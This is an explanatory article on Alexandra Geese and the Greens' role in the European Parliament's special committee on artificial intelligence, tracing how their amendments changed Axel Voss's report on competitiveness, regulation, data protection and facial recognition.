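# Alexandra Geese in the European Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence (AIDA), 2020–2022

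## What was the AIDA committee, and what part did Alexandra Geese play in it?

The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) was a temporary committee of the European Parliament that studied artificial intelligence from September 2020 to March 2022. Its main output was a report by Axel Voss, a German conservative from the European People's Party (EPP). Parliament adopted the report in May 2022 as a statement of its political position. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, was a member of AIDA and organised the committee work of her group, Greens/EFA, in which Greens sit with regionalist parties. The Greens opposed Voss's first draft, but Geese voted for the negotiated text.

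### Mandate and hearings

In June 2020, Parliament voted 574 to 41, with 72 abstentions, to create the committee. The European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* gave AIDA 33 members and a 12-month term. Its first task was to analyse how AI would affect the EU economy, in fields ranging from skills and health to defence and e-government. It also had to investigate the difficulties of deploying AI and the technology's contribution to business value and growth, and to study the strategies of countries outside the EU. At the end of its term, it had to give Parliament's permanent ("standing") committees an evaluation with common EU goals and a roadmap for reaching them.

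These are mostly economic questions. The official summary does not list fundamental rights among the tasks, although two of the four Commission papers AIDA was to start from dealt with trust in AI and with safety and liability. A rapporteur who wrote mainly about competitiveness could fairly claim to be doing what Parliament had asked.

The committee first met on 23 September 2020 and elected Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew Europe, as chair by acclamation. The European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work* lists four vice-chairs, two each from the two biggest groups, the EPP and the Socialists and Democrats (S&D). No Green was chair or vice-chair, so the Greens had to influence the committee through their coordinator, their negotiator and their votes.

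Parliament later extended the term to 18 months. In that time AIDA held 30 hearings, ten workshops and eight coordinators' meetings, by the count of Chiappetta (2023), in *Navigating the AI frontier*, a discourse analysis of two of the hearings. (Chiappetta gives the committee 34 full members. The decision's figure of 33 looks right, since 33 members voted on the report in March 2022.)

The subjects followed the list of fields in the mandate. The committee took up AI and the Green Deal, the EU's climate programme, in January 2021 and the competitiveness of European firms in March. There Tudorache warned that those who were not digitally competitive would fall behind whatever their present position, according to the European Parliament press release *Artificial intelligence*. Agriculture followed in June, data strategy in September and transport in October. The committee held no separate hearing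 on bias until 30 November 2021. Chiappetta writes that members did not treat bias as a central topic at first and added the hearing after experts raised it.

AIDA also published working papers after hearings. The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘AI, Agriculture and Food Security’*, for example, contains a summary of what the experts told the panels, followed by contributions from the political groups. Each group could use its contribution to put its reading of a hearing in writing, but these collective texts are little evidence of what any one member thought.

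### Why the report could not bind anyone

Voss's text was an own-initiative report, which Parliament writes without being asked. When the full Parliament adopts one, it becomes a resolution. A resolution tells the Commission, the member states and the public what Parliament thinks and what it wants them to do, but it doesn't bind them. An EU law requires a proposal from the Commission, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then have to agree on its wording.

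The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, was on that path. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, seven months into AIDA's work, and it was still under negotiation when AIDA finished. AIDA could not amend the proposal through its own report, but its members and the Internal Market Committee questioned Commission Vice-President Margrethe Vestager about it. European Interest's *MEPs debate new “AI Act” with EC VP Margrethe Vestager* covered the debate.

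The report could commit Parliament to a position before the AI Act was settled. Voss's draft included views on who should enforce the coming AI rules, for instance, and a group that got its preference into the resolution could quote it later in the negotiations on the Act. That is probably why the members fought so hard over a document without legal force.

### From the draft to the plenary vote

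Voss's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021) warned that the EU was falling behind in a global race for AI. Nearly all of its 37 pages are a motion for a resolution in numbered paragraphs. The draft is dated 2 November 2021, and Voss presented it to the committee on 9 November. Members had until noon on 16 December to table amendments. They tabled at least 1,384, which is the highest amendment number in the European Parliament's *Ändringsförslag 1109* (2021), the Swedish version of the last of five volumes.

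An amendment of this kind rewrites, deletes or adds a single paragraph. The volumes print the draft's wording on the left and the member's on the right. For example, in paragraph 104 of the draft, Voss called for a mechanism to supervise the enforcement of AI laws across the EU, and preferred a European AI Board to a "costly new EU Agency". The European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021) contains nine competing versions of that paragraph. A group of Socialists wanted the agency. Members of Renew wrote that they "strongly" preferred the board and wanted seats on it for the private sector. Voss amended his own draft to give business, research and civil-society organisations a place without a vote. The Greens kept the call for a supervisory mechanism and cut everything after it, including the references to the board and the agency.

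Two Renew members, Andrus Ansip and Stéphane Séjourné, signed the amendment that strengthened the preference for a board, but they also signed another with Tudorache that removed it. Amendments at this stage are partly bargaining positions, so it is risky to infer a member's settled view from one.

A committee cannot sensibly vote separately on 1,384 amendments, which can include nine incompatible versions of one paragraph. The groups' negotiators and the rapporteur therefore work out compromise amendments, each of which replaces several separate ones. By a committee debate on 10 February 2022, AIDA's negotiators had finished only the first chapter and parts of the second, such as AI in medicine, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss’ report*. The Green Deal and job security were among the issues still open, with less than six weeks to go.

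On 22 March 2022, the committee voted on the amendments in the morning and on the whole report in the afternoon. According to the minutes, the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022), it adopted every compromise amendment, and all the separate amendments they covered lapsed. It then adopted the report, and all three Greens who took part voted for it. AIDA's mandate ended the next day. The full Parliament adopted the text on 3 May 2022.

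The committee never votes on an amendment that lapses, so the voting list can't be used to count the Greens' successes. Finding them requires comparing the draft with the final text paragraph by paragraph. Even where the wording moved in the Greens' direction, other groups had to agree to the change and may have asked for the same thing. The Greens cast only three of the 33 votes that day and could not have carried anything alone.

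### Coordinator and negotiator

Geese entered the European Parliament in 2019 and joined AIDA when it began work in September 2020. In a biographical note, EIGE, the EU's institute for gender equality, lists her as the Greens' coordinator in AIDA and the group's member responsible for the Digital Services Act. Parliament was negotiating that law, which sets out the duties of online platforms, in the same years. The Greens/EFA page *Alexandra Geese* lists her AIDA post and her full membership of the Internal Market Committee.

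A coordinator runs a political group's business in a committee. Under Parliament's rules of procedure, the coordinators of all the groups meet with the chair to prepare the committee's decisions, especially on procedure and the choice of rapporteurs. A committee may authorise them to take some decisions on its behalf, but not to adopt reports or amendments. Within the group, the coordinator typically assigns work and speaking time.

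A shadow rapporteur follows a single report. Each group may appoint one to negotiate the wording with the rapporteur and find compromises on its behalf. Sometimes one member is both coordinator and shadow rapporteur. In AIDA, the EPP had Eva Maydell as coordinator and Voss as rapporteur, and the two wrote a joint contribution to the EPP Group's booklet of conclusions on the committee.

The Greens seem to have done the same, with Damian Boeselager as the negotiator. Geese and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, were full members of AIDA. Boeselager was only a substitute, who could attend and speak but could vote only in place of an absent full member. Yet he signed all four of the Greens' amendments among numbers 826 to 840 and 1109 to 1126 "on behalf of the Greens/EFA Group". One was the cut to paragraph 104. Two others added paragraphs on regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials in which developers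 test a product with some rules relaxed) and on forums for consulting business and society. The fourth deleted Voss's plan for a leading European AI centre that would cost about a billion euros a year for ten years.

Boeselager was very likely the group's shadow rapporteur, because shadow rapporteurs sign amendments for the whole group. The signature does not prove it, since the amendment volumes print names and groups without titles. Geese's name is on none of these 33 amendments, but she may have signed others among the 1,384.

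Because of this division of labour, credit for the Greens' attempts to change Voss's draft goes to the group, or to Boeselager as the member who tabled the amendment. Geese may well have helped shape the group's position, as coordinators usually do, but coordinators' meetings do not produce texts attributed to individual members. By contrast, she negotiated for the Greens herself on the Digital Services Act, which is a binding law.

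### Geese at the hearings

Few of Geese's own words in AIDA are easy to trace, because the committee's minutes list who spoke but not what they said. Judging by the minutes, the Greens seem to have rotated their speakers. In the panels with a full list of speakers, the group had one turn each time, and at least five of its members took a turn during 2021.

Geese attended the Green Deal hearing on 27 January 2021, but the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal, Réunion du 27 janvier 2021* (2021) does not list her among the speakers. Van Sparrentak spoke for the Greens in the first panel, and David Cormand, a French Green who also attended as a full member, spoke in the second. On 30 September, Boeselager spoke for the group in an exchange with Kilian Gross, a Commission official who worked on AI policy, according to minutes of the European Parliament (2021). Sergey Lagodinsky spoke for the Greens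 in a hearing panel later that morning and, by Chiappetta's account, worried that privately controlled AI systems might take over public functions from people.

Geese certainly spoke at one hearing, the one on bias on 30 November 2021. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal, Réunion du 30 novembre 2021* (2021) lists her in the first panel, on how bias affects the development of trustworthy AI. Four experts had opened the panel: Michael O'Flaherty, director of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency; Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist; Victoria Espinel, head of the software industry association BSA; and Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights organisation Access Now. In the second panel, Van Sparrentak asked whether some decisions should be left entirely to people, since a person can explain and justify them.

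Geese argued that developers should involve the groups whom an AI system affects. Chiappetta reports from the transcript that she saw this as a way to make up for the technology industry's lack of diversity. She took the idea from Germany's coalition agreement, which her party had concluded with the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats that same month. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member of the conservative ECR group who was also on the panel, questioned the premise, asking whether a decision that an AI system reached from objective, well-structured data could be discriminatory at all. Chiappetta doubts Geese's remedy for a different reason, arguing that more diversity does not by itself address the inequalities of power behind the technology.

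Voss had presented his draft three weeks earlier, but the deadline for amendments was still 16 days away, so the exchange could inform changes to the draft. Still, one intervention in a committee that held 30 hearings is weak evidence of what Geese herself thought about AI policy. Chiappetta also cautions that party affiliation shapes what every member in the study asks and how they ask it, and that a question at a hearing may reflect the group's priorities more than the speaker's own.

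## Why did the Greens object to the draft's picture of a global AI race?

The Greens had two main objections to how Voss described AI. He treated Europe's weakness as a defeat in a race between countries, whereas they blamed much of it on a few companies that dominate digital markets. He also wrote that nearly all AI was harmless, and they replied that AI was already discriminating against people. They agreed with him that Europe invested far less in AI than the US or China.

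### Voss's case

In paragraph 2 of the draft, Voss described a global technology race in which decision makers saw digital sovereignty, roughly a country's control over its own technology, as a condition of being a great power. He wrote that Europe had set the world's standards for centuries but had fallen behind in an economy where the winner takes most (paragraph 3). He said Europe failed to turn its inventions into products, so foreign companies took its best ideas, people and firms, and only eight of the top 200 digital companies were based in the EU (paragraph 5).

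In the same paragraph, Voss connected the worry about company rankings to how Europeans live, writing that Europe's high wages and generous welfare systems depended financially on competing with the rest of the world. In paragraph 6 he concluded that the race had become a "fight for survival". He wrote that if the EU did not act quickly, it would become a "digital colony" of China, the US and other states, and would risk losing its political stability, social security and individual liberties.

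Voss put it more mildly when he presented the draft to the committee. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence development, draft ‘Voss’ report presented to European Parliament*, he warned that EU values could be marginalised and European companies sidelined, and pointed to what China and the US had already invested.

Voss's evidence comes in the draft's third chapter. These are his main figures, from paragraphs 87 to 94:

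| | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2018 | €3.4 billion | €31 billion | €21 billion |
| Venture capital and private equity | €1.2 billion | €12.3 billion | €4.8 billion |
| Public investment per year | €1 billion | €5.1 billion | up to €6.8 billion |
| Companies among the 100 leading in AI | 4 | the vast majority | 3 |
| Share of AI start-ups | 22% | 40% | 11% |
| Purchases of AI companies, 2020 | 30 | 130 | 3 |

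He added that only 7% of EU companies used AI. He acknowledged that private investment was rising strongly and that EU public funding for AI research had grown by 70%. But he concluded in paragraphs 98 to 101 that the US led, that China could overtake it by 2030 or earlier, and that the EU was behind both "in virtually every category". Brexit had made things worse by taking London and its 1,000 AI companies out of the EU.

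The investment figures support Voss. Private investors put about nine times as much into AI in the US as in the EU, and about six times as much in China. But the EU had twice China's share of start-ups, one more company in the top 100 and ten times as many acquisitions, so "virtually every category" is fair for the US but too strong for China. Some of the data was also old by late 2021 (the start-up shares come from a 2018 paper). Even a large investment gap doesn't show that the EU's survival is under threat, and Voss asserted the link to wages and welfare in a single clause, without figures.

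Besides cutting rules, he wanted the EU to quadruple its efforts in research, skills, infrastructure and investment, and to regulate AI first, in a way that was friendly to innovation. He considered regulation the one area where the EU was ahead, and thought it could export its standards as it had with the GDPR, its law on personal data.

### Countries or companies?

Bertuzzi (2022), a journalist who covered the end of AIDA's work, reported that the progressive groups criticised the draft's overall narrative as too focused on an international competition in which the EU was inevitably falling behind.

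The Greens' version of this criticism is in the European Parliament's *Amendements 1* (2021), the French edition of the first volume of amendments. The Greens proposed 20 of its first 163 amendments, including at least one to 14 of the draft's first 15 paragraphs. Boeselager signed all 20 for the group, and Geese did not sign any. Two Socialists, Brando Benifei and Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, co-signed eight of the 20, including most of those on competition.

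In Amendment 56, Boeselager and the two Socialists wanted to add a paragraph saying that most technology companies have customers, shareholders, employees and suppliers in many countries. They argued that the economic and social harm from an oligopoly, a market that a few firms control, depends on how the market works, not on where those firms are based. If that is right, a dominant European platform would harm its customers about as much as an American one does, and overtaking the US would not solve the problem.

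Voss could have pointed out that a company's headquarters do matter for some things, such as which government can put pressure on it. Much of his worry was about dependence on other states, which the amendment does not address, since it deals with the harms of market power. In amendment 47, the Greens rewrote paragraph 2 to acknowledge that AI had a geopolitical side, but attributed this to the wealth and technical capability that build up in the economies that spend most on AI. They left out the race and the shift of power away from the West.

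The two sides also disagreed about why American platforms had done so well. Voss attributed their success to Europe's failure to commercialise its inventions. In amendment 74 the Greens attributed it to the nature of digital business. An online service can grow at little extra cost and becomes more useful as more people join (a network effect), so a few platforms can end up with most of the market, the best talent and extraordinary profits. In amendment 77 the Greens added that the EU had lacked the laws to keep competition fair. They warned that the companies dominating the data economy could come to dominate AI too, and called for stronger rules and much more money to enforce them.

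Voss had seen this danger too. In paragraph 52 he warned that the largest technology companies collected most of the data behind AI and could use their dominance to gain more of it. In the next paragraph he wrote that small firms with promising ideas often grew too slowly and failed, or were bought by large companies. He also called for a reform of competition law. The draft thus gives two reasons why smaller European developers struggle to get data. One is that the platforms hold it. The other, in paragraph 92, is that European developers face strict data protection rules, a lack of shared data spaces and limits on moving data across borders. In their changes to the introduction, the Greens took up only the first.

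This part of the dispute was partly about order. Voss opened with foreign rivals and left market power to a later chapter, while the Greens wanted it in the opening pages. They kept some of his facts. In Amendment 55, they wrote that Europe invests clearly less than the US or China but is still competitive in AI research, and they repeated his figure of eight companies in the top 200.

The Greens proposed deleting only two of the 15 paragraphs, paragraph 6 on the fight for survival and the digital colony, and paragraph 15 on AI's potential. A group of Socialists went further and proposed deleting paragraphs 2 to 6. Benifei and Kumpula-Natri signed both these deletions and the Greens' rewrites, presumably to keep both options open for the negotiations.

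### What changed in the final report

Much of the Greens' wording reappears in the opening of the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), which the committee adopted in March. Paragraph 5, the clearest case, contains amendment 74 almost word for word, followed by the warning from amendment 77 that dominance in the data economy is likely to extend to AI. The paragraph omits the call for stronger rules and enforcement, but includes Voss's eight companies and a line on the digital single market that members of Renew had asked for.

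Other Green phrases are scattered through the first eight paragraphs:

- Paragraph 1 has their demand that the digital transition fully respect fundamental rights and serve humanity, and their point that it affects people differently depending on where they live and how well off they are.
- In paragraph 2, "competition" replaces "race", and the explanation is the one from amendment 47.
- Paragraph 3 has their contrast between low investment and competitive research.
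- Paragraph 7 has their warning that AI could reduce human agency, meaning people's ability to act and decide for themselves.

The Greens can claim less credit for the most noticeable change, the toning down of paragraph 6, which they had wanted to delete entirely. Members tabled eight amendments to the paragraph. Seven dropped the "digital colony", including one from Voss and his EPP colleagues, who instead wrote that the EU would end up at the mercy of China, the US and other states. The committee chose a milder warning, close to an amendment from Renew, that the EU would have to follow rules and standards set by others. It also replaced the "fight for survival" with a "priority", the word that the Italian member Sabrina Pignedoli had proposed.

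Two other changes that might look Green came from the Socialists. Paragraph 4 of the draft described only authoritarian states and their proxies as using digital tools to manipulate people. The final report adds "some corporate actors", as Eva Kaili and four other Socialists had asked. The Greens' own amendment to that paragraph focused on abuse by public authorities and toned down Voss's reference to an "existential threat" to democratic societies. Paragraph 8's statement that some uses of AI can endanger fundamental rights, and that policymakers should deal with them, comes from another Socialist amendment.

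These opening paragraphs omit several Green additions. In amendment 56, the Greens argued that the costs of an oligopoly do not depend on where its companies are based. In another addition, they listed the rights that AI puts at risk, from equality before the law to effective legal remedies, and warned that the rapid growth of AI could strain environmental resources and undermine the EU's climate goals. A third addition concerned people who cannot retrain fast enough and may lose their jobs or their place in society.

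Voss also revised some of his own text. The draft put AI's expected contribution to the world economy by 2030 at €11 billion and called this almost as much as China's GDP. He corrected the figure to trillions and removed a comparison of AI to a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire.

His basic message survived all this. Paragraph 3 still describes Europe as falling behind, and paragraph 8 refers to a "global contest for AI leadership" and stresses the importance of European competitiveness. The plenary kept this message too. An official summary of the resolution, the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), describes the EU as lagging behind China and the US, with the risk that others, often undemocratic, will develop future standards without much European input. The Greens and their allies were more successful at changing the report's explanation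 of Europe's weakness than at shifting its focus away from competitiveness.

### How much of AI is risky?

In paragraph 14 of the draft, Voss wrote that the vast majority of AI systems in use were almost or completely free of risk. His examples included machine translation, gaming machines and factory robots that repeat one task. He concluded that only a very small number of uses were risky and that only those needed regulation. In paragraph 15, he therefore argued that public debate should focus more on AI's enormous potential, from fighting climate change, pandemics and starvation to personalised medicine and assisted living.

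The description in these paragraphs supports the draft's position on regulation. If risky uses are very rare, a law that covers only those uses can leave almost all AI unregulated.

The Greens changed "the vast majority" to "many" and deleted the conclusion about regulation. They also took machine translation off the list of harmless examples, because even an application that seems free of risk can reproduce and reinforce discrimination. For instance, a program might translate a gender-neutral sentence about a nurse as one about a woman. This is a good counterexample to the claim that such systems carry no risk. The amendment did not ask for translation software to face the same controls as, say, a system that selects job applicants, and the example doesn't show that it should.

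Boeselager, too, focused on discrimination when the committee debated the amendments on 13 January 2022, judging by the headline of Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Damian Boeselager insists on need to fight against discrimination*.

The Greens and the Left group both proposed deleting paragraph 15, but the committee kept its idea. According to the European Parliament's press release on the committee vote, the adopted text called for public debate to focus on AI's "enormous potential to complement humans". The words "to complement humans" shift the emphasis slightly from the draft, which didn't mention complementing people in this passage. A group of Socialists had asked for such a reference.

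### General AI and superintelligence

Voss also thought that many fears of AI were misplaced. In paragraph 12 he wrote that AI could solve only tasks in narrow fields, such as chess or facial recognition, and did not understand what it was doing. In paragraph 13 he wrote that many fears rested on the hypothetical ideas of general AI, artificial superintelligence and a "singularity", in which machines might escape human control, and that there were significant doubts about whether such AI was possible. General-purpose models have since learned to write software and prove theorems, so AI is no longer limited to narrow tasks.

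The Greens did not challenge it at the time. They made two tiny wording changes to paragraph 12 and left the doubts in paragraph 13 as they were, adding only that AI had already caused demonstrable harm, such as racial and sex discrimination. They agreed with Voss that superintelligence was speculative, but he took this as a reason to worry less about AI, while they wanted to look at the harm it was already doing.

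Benifei and a group of other Socialists came closest to anticipating what happened next. They agreed that general AI was not in sight, but wanted to add that leading research institutions were now aiming for multi-purpose systems, which brought new opportunities and risks. They also cited experts who thought that slightly improved versions of existing systems, given more data and computing power, might replace human intellectual abilities across a wide range of tasks. In his own amendment, Voss called the idea of intelligent machines endangering humanity improbable, but thought it prudent to invest in research, monitoring and precautions.

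## Which of the draft's positions on regulation and fundamental rights did the Greens try to change?

The Greens wanted to delete Voss's case for self-regulation and his exemption for AI that companies supply to each other, and to protect a rule on the quality of training data. But they backed regulatory sandboxes in almost the same words as Voss, and accepted his view that unbiased data does not exist. Geese spoke out on facial recognition in October 2021, a month before Voss presented his draft.

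### Should companies regulate low-risk AI themselves?

Voss had argued that almost all AI was harmless, and in paragraph 108 he concluded that lawmakers should not regulate AI as a technology. Instead, the type, intensity and timing of any intervention should depend "solely" on the type of risk that a use of AI creates. He wrote that only a minority of uses were high-risk and needed legislation. For the "vast majority", which were low-risk, he wanted companies to regulate themselves "by choosing measures that deliver the best outcomes". In his explanatory statement, he argued that limiting strict rules to high-risk AI would leave room for innovation and spare companies a regulatory burden.

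He had a point about cost, since strict checks on something like a spam filter would be expensive and protect few people. But paragraph 108 left companies to judge for themselves which outcomes were best, without checks by a public authority. If lawmakers wrongly classed a use as low-risk, the people it harmed would have to rely on older laws.

The Greens proposed deleting the whole paragraph (amendment 860), as did nine Socialists (858) and The Left (859). The volume of amendments contains no reasons for these deletions, but the groups' neighbouring amendments suggest that they had different aims. The Left argued that a risk-based approach could not protect human rights, because low-risk systems would escape proper oversight, and wanted to ban systems that directly contradict fundamental rights. The Socialists welcomed the AI Act's several levels of risk, but wrote that "low-risk" did not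 mean "risk-free". The Greens offered no replacement text, and they did not try to change paragraph 106, in which Voss endorsed a risk-based legal framework. They probably objected to self-regulation rather than to matching rules to risks.

The committee rewrote the paragraph instead of deleting it. It became paragraph 133 of the European Parliament's final report:

| Draft, paragraph 108 | Final report, paragraph 133 | Closest amendment |
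|---|---|---|
| AI as a technology should not be regulated | It is "not always" AI as a technology that should be regulated | 862, three Renew members |
| Intervention depends solely on the type of risk | Intervention is proportionate to the type of "individual and/or societal risk" | 861, five Socialists |
| High-risk uses are a minority, low-risk uses the vast majority | Two categories, without a claim about their size | None with this wording |
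| Only high-risk uses need legislative safeguards | High-risk uses need "strict additional" safeguards | 861, five Socialists |
| Companies regulate low-risk uses themselves | Low-risk uses may often require transparency towards users and consumers | 863, nine Socialists |

Three groups had asked for self-regulation to be removed from the draft, and it was. The Greens can claim some of the credit, but the new wording came from the Socialists and Renew. The five Socialists who tabled amendment 861 had also signed their group's deletion amendment, so they too had a fallback.

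Under the draft, a shop, for example, could decide whether to tell customers that they were talking to a chatbot, whereas the final text allows for a legal duty to tell them. The Commission had already included such a duty in its proposal for the AI Act, so the committee moved closer to the Commission on this point.

The next paragraph of the draft listed criteria for calling a use high-risk, such as its context, the severity of the possible harm and whether the harm was reversible. The Greens, the nine Socialists and Tudorache, the committee's chair, all proposed deleting the paragraph. The committee kept a shorter list and tied it to harm that breaches fundamental rights or health and safety rules. It did not adopt an addition from Voss himself that would have counted general AI systems as high-risk by default, which was stricter than anything the Greens proposed for these two paragraphs.

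### Definition, supervision and deals between companies

A law's definition of AI determines which software it covers. In paragraph 107, Voss wanted Parliament and the Council to align their definition with the concepts and standards of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. He thought this would help the EU shape international rules. The Greens and the nine Socialists proposed deleting the paragraph. Neither group gave a reason, but they may have wanted to avoid committing to a definition while the AI Act was under negotiation. The committee kept a weaker version of the request. Paragraph 132 of the final report recommends the OECD's terms "as inspiration" and repeats Voss's argument about influence. Paragraph 12 describes AI systems in words close to the OECD's definition.

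On supervision, the Greens had kept only Voss's call for an adequately resourced enforcement mechanism. The final report has one line on the subject, a call for "consistent EU-wide coordination, implementation and enforcement of AI-related legislation", taken almost word for word from the opening of the Renew amendment in favour of a European AI Board. So the committee left open the choice between the board and an EU agency, which suited the Greens, but it also dropped the enforcement mechanism and its resources.

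The Greens had much more success changing the draft's position on business-to-business AI. In paragraph 110, Voss argued that consumers needed legal protection, but that companies could settle liability and other legal questions among themselves by contract, faster and more cheaply. He wrote that new legal obligations disproportionately burdened small firms and start-ups and made it harder for them to attract investment, so these firms would benefit from an exemption for AI supplied to other businesses.

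But a contract protects a company only if the company can negotiate the terms. A start-up that builds its product on a large provider's AI service usually has to accept the provider's terms. Four Renew members who supported the exemption conceded that small firms often negotiate from a weaker position.

The Left and the Socialists wanted to delete the paragraph, while the Greens rewrote it in amendment 876. They agreed that contracts could settle many questions quickly and cheaply, but added that legislation might be necessary to protect smaller businesses from dominant ones. The dangers they named were lock-in (where a customer can't easily leave a supplier), barriers to entering a market, and one side knowing much more than the other. They also warned against overburdening small firms with complex laws, because large companies can afford big legal departments. Paragraph 136 of the European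 Parliament's final report reproduces nearly all of this and drops the exemption. The Greens had kept Voss's concern for small firms but used it to argue against his conclusion, which probably made the text easier for other groups to accept.

### Sandboxes, standards and ethics

In amendments 838 and 839, the Greens and Voss both described regulatory sandboxes as a "unique chance" for developers to experiment under supervision but "outside the strict application of regulatory rules", and as spaces "in which to challenge existing legislation". The Greens left out two of Voss's phrases, one about detecting regulatory obstacles to innovation and one suggesting that the new business models might protect users better than the original rules.

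The resemblance is probably there because the Greens seem to have taken paragraphs from a longer version of Voss's draft and edited them. Voss explained in the official draft that a character limit had forced him to cut many recommendations from its fourth chapter, and that he would bring them back as amendments. On the day of the presentation, he put the complete 55-page version on his website, 18 pages longer than the official one. Two more of the Greens' amendments also resemble his.

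The Left was far more suspicious of sandboxes. In amendment 1111, it warned that companies testing AI in them would not have to meet all data protection requirements, and called sandboxes the industry lobby's main route for introducing high-risk AI. The committee supported sandboxes but dropped the phrases about escaping the strict application of the rules and challenging existing legislation. Paragraph 129 of the final report defines sandboxes as controlled environments for testing AI systems before they reach the market. The Greens had asked for looser wording on sandboxes than Parliament adopted.

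The Greens also tried to change Voss's position on technical standards. A law usually sets general requirements, and a standard spells out how a product can meet them, so the people who write the standards decide much of what the law means in practice. Voss wanted "industry-led voluntary standards" that matched international ones. The Greens wanted standards from a wider range of stakeholders. They wrote that neither regulators nor dominant companies should dictate standards, and that the best ones should emerge from fair competition within the EU.

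Paragraph 124 of the European Parliament's final report combines the Greens' references to stakeholders and fair competition with Voss's request that the Commission ask the European standards bodies for standards sooner. It omits the explicit warning against regulators and dominant firms. Voss had also proposed public-private partnerships to build "industrial interests" into software code. The Greens proposed broader consultation forums instead, and changed the phrase to "societal and business interests". The committee adopted the Greens' text but shortened the phrase to "societal interests".

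The Greens also largely wrote the final paragraph on ethics. Voss had proposed three categories of principles. The first, which included avoiding harm and respecting human dignity, would be mandatory. The other two, on good practice and sustainability, would only be recommended for most companies. He added that ethical guidelines should not set stricter rules for AI than already applied to human or automated actions. In amendment 879, the Greens replaced the categories with a single paragraph that kept the mandatory principles, added fundamental rights to them and removed the limit on strictness. Paragraph 137 of the final report follows the Greens' text almost word for word. Members from Renew, The Left and the far-right Identity and Democracy group had also asked to remove the limit.

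### Data protection

Voss criticised the GDPR in several chapters of the draft. In paragraph 25 he blamed legal uncertainty in health research on the law's extra legal steps, its limits on time and purpose, and differing national interpretations. He wrote that its consent rules made medical data hard to reuse, which delayed scientific discoveries. In paragraph 59 he argued that autonomous AI conflicted with some of the law's basic principles, including purpose limitation, which restricts the use of personal data to the purpose they were collected for, and data minimisation, which requires organisations to collect no more data than they need.

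This conflict is real, because developers of machine-learning systems often want as much data as possible and may not know in advance what they will find in it. In paragraph 68, Voss added that overly strict data protection could cause bias by limiting training data. He had a point, since a developer with little data about a group can't easily test how a system treats its members. But he did not weigh these drawbacks against what the principles protect. For example, a patient who gives a hospital data for a diagnosis may have good reasons for not wanting a company to use it for something else.

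The official draft contains these complaints but no request to amend the GDPR. The closest it comes is a sentence in the explanatory statement saying that current frameworks do not allow timely access to data or enough sharing, and need revision. The draft's chapter on data has one paragraph, compared with 13 in the final report. If Voss had specific reforms in mind, they were probably among the recommendations he cut for length. He returned to the subject in amendment 837, where he asked the EU to learn from the GDPR's "flaws", such as low compliance. He wrote that checks by courts and regulators after the fact would "only scratch the surface" because technology changes faster than the law.

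The committee kept the practical complaints but changed the diagnosis. In the European Parliament's final report:

- The answer to the problems in health research is an "efficient and uniform application" of the GDPR (paragraph 35).
- The clash between AI and the GDPR's principles has disappeared, and developers would simply find more consistent interpretations useful (paragraph 75).
- A lack of training data can still cause bias, but the report no longer blames data protection for the lack (paragraph 93).
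- European developers still face a data problem that American and Chinese ones do not, but because of the incomplete single market, not strict privacy rules (paragraph 110).
- Data protection authorities need better equipment and more technical expertise (paragraph 153).

Paragraph 129 even reverses amendment 837, using Voss's argument about the pace of technology to call for "effective ex post enforcement by courts and regulatory agencies", an approach he had considered inadequate on its own.

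These changes suited the Greens, but the final wording does not show who obtained them. Paragraph 93 also lists a lack of diversity in development teams as a source of bias. Geese had raised the industry's lack of diversity at the hearing on 30 November 2021, but that does not prove she was responsible for the sentence.

### Facial recognition and the "AI police state"

Biometric systems identify people by features such as their face, voice or fingerprints. On 6 October 2021, a month before Voss's draft, Parliament adopted a report on AI in criminal law that asked for a ban on biometric processing by law enforcement that leads to mass surveillance in public places. Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against such surveillance, lists two further demands from Parliament in its summary *Our voices have been heard*: a permanent ban on automated recognition of other features, such as gait and voice,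 in public places, and a ban on police use of private databases like that of the company Clearview AI.

Geese made her remark during the dispute over that report. Some members wanted to weaken it with amendments that, according to Sarah Chander of the digital-rights network EDRi, told the police to use "the utmost caution" with facial recognition and predictive policing. Computer Weekly quoted Geese as calling it "simply outrageous" that the conservatives were still pushing "their idea of an AI police state". She pointed out that more than 60,000 Europeans had signed the campaign's petition and the responsible committee had already called for a ban. Parliament rejected the amendments.

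"Police state" was an exaggeration, since the amendments called for caution, but the disagreement was serious. Geese wanted to ban biometric mass surveillance, while her opponents would have let the police use the technology and trusted them to be careful. Her statement makes her own view clear, but it was not about Voss's draft, which did not yet exist in its official form.

Her group, Greens/EFA, gave more of the reasoning in *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021), which put the error rate of facial surveillance at up to 99%. This figure makes sense if it refers to the share of alarms that are false. If cameras scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are suspects, and flag one innocent person in a thousand, the police get about 100 false alarms and at most ten correct ones. Over 90% of the alarms are then wrong, even though the system is rarely wrong about any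 one face. The group's German press release on the same vote, *Europäisches Parlament stimmt für Verbot biometrischer Massenüberwachung*, included a statement that such surveillance casts suspicion on many innocent people and systematically discriminates against under-represented groups.

Voss listed the October resolution among the draft's references but took a different position. In paragraph 61 he complained that many policymakers demanded categorical bans without analysing whether these were necessary and proportionate, and warned that bans could harm innovation, security and even fundamental rights. In paragraph 62 he called biometric systems potentially "highly appropriate and beneficial" for purposes such as searching databases of criminal suspects, identifying victims of human trafficking, keeping children away from pornography, preventing welfare fraud and penalising illegal parking.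 In paragraph 151 he supported using real-time facial recognition "in select locations" against serious crime, and wrote that well-made algorithms could be more neutral than human officers.

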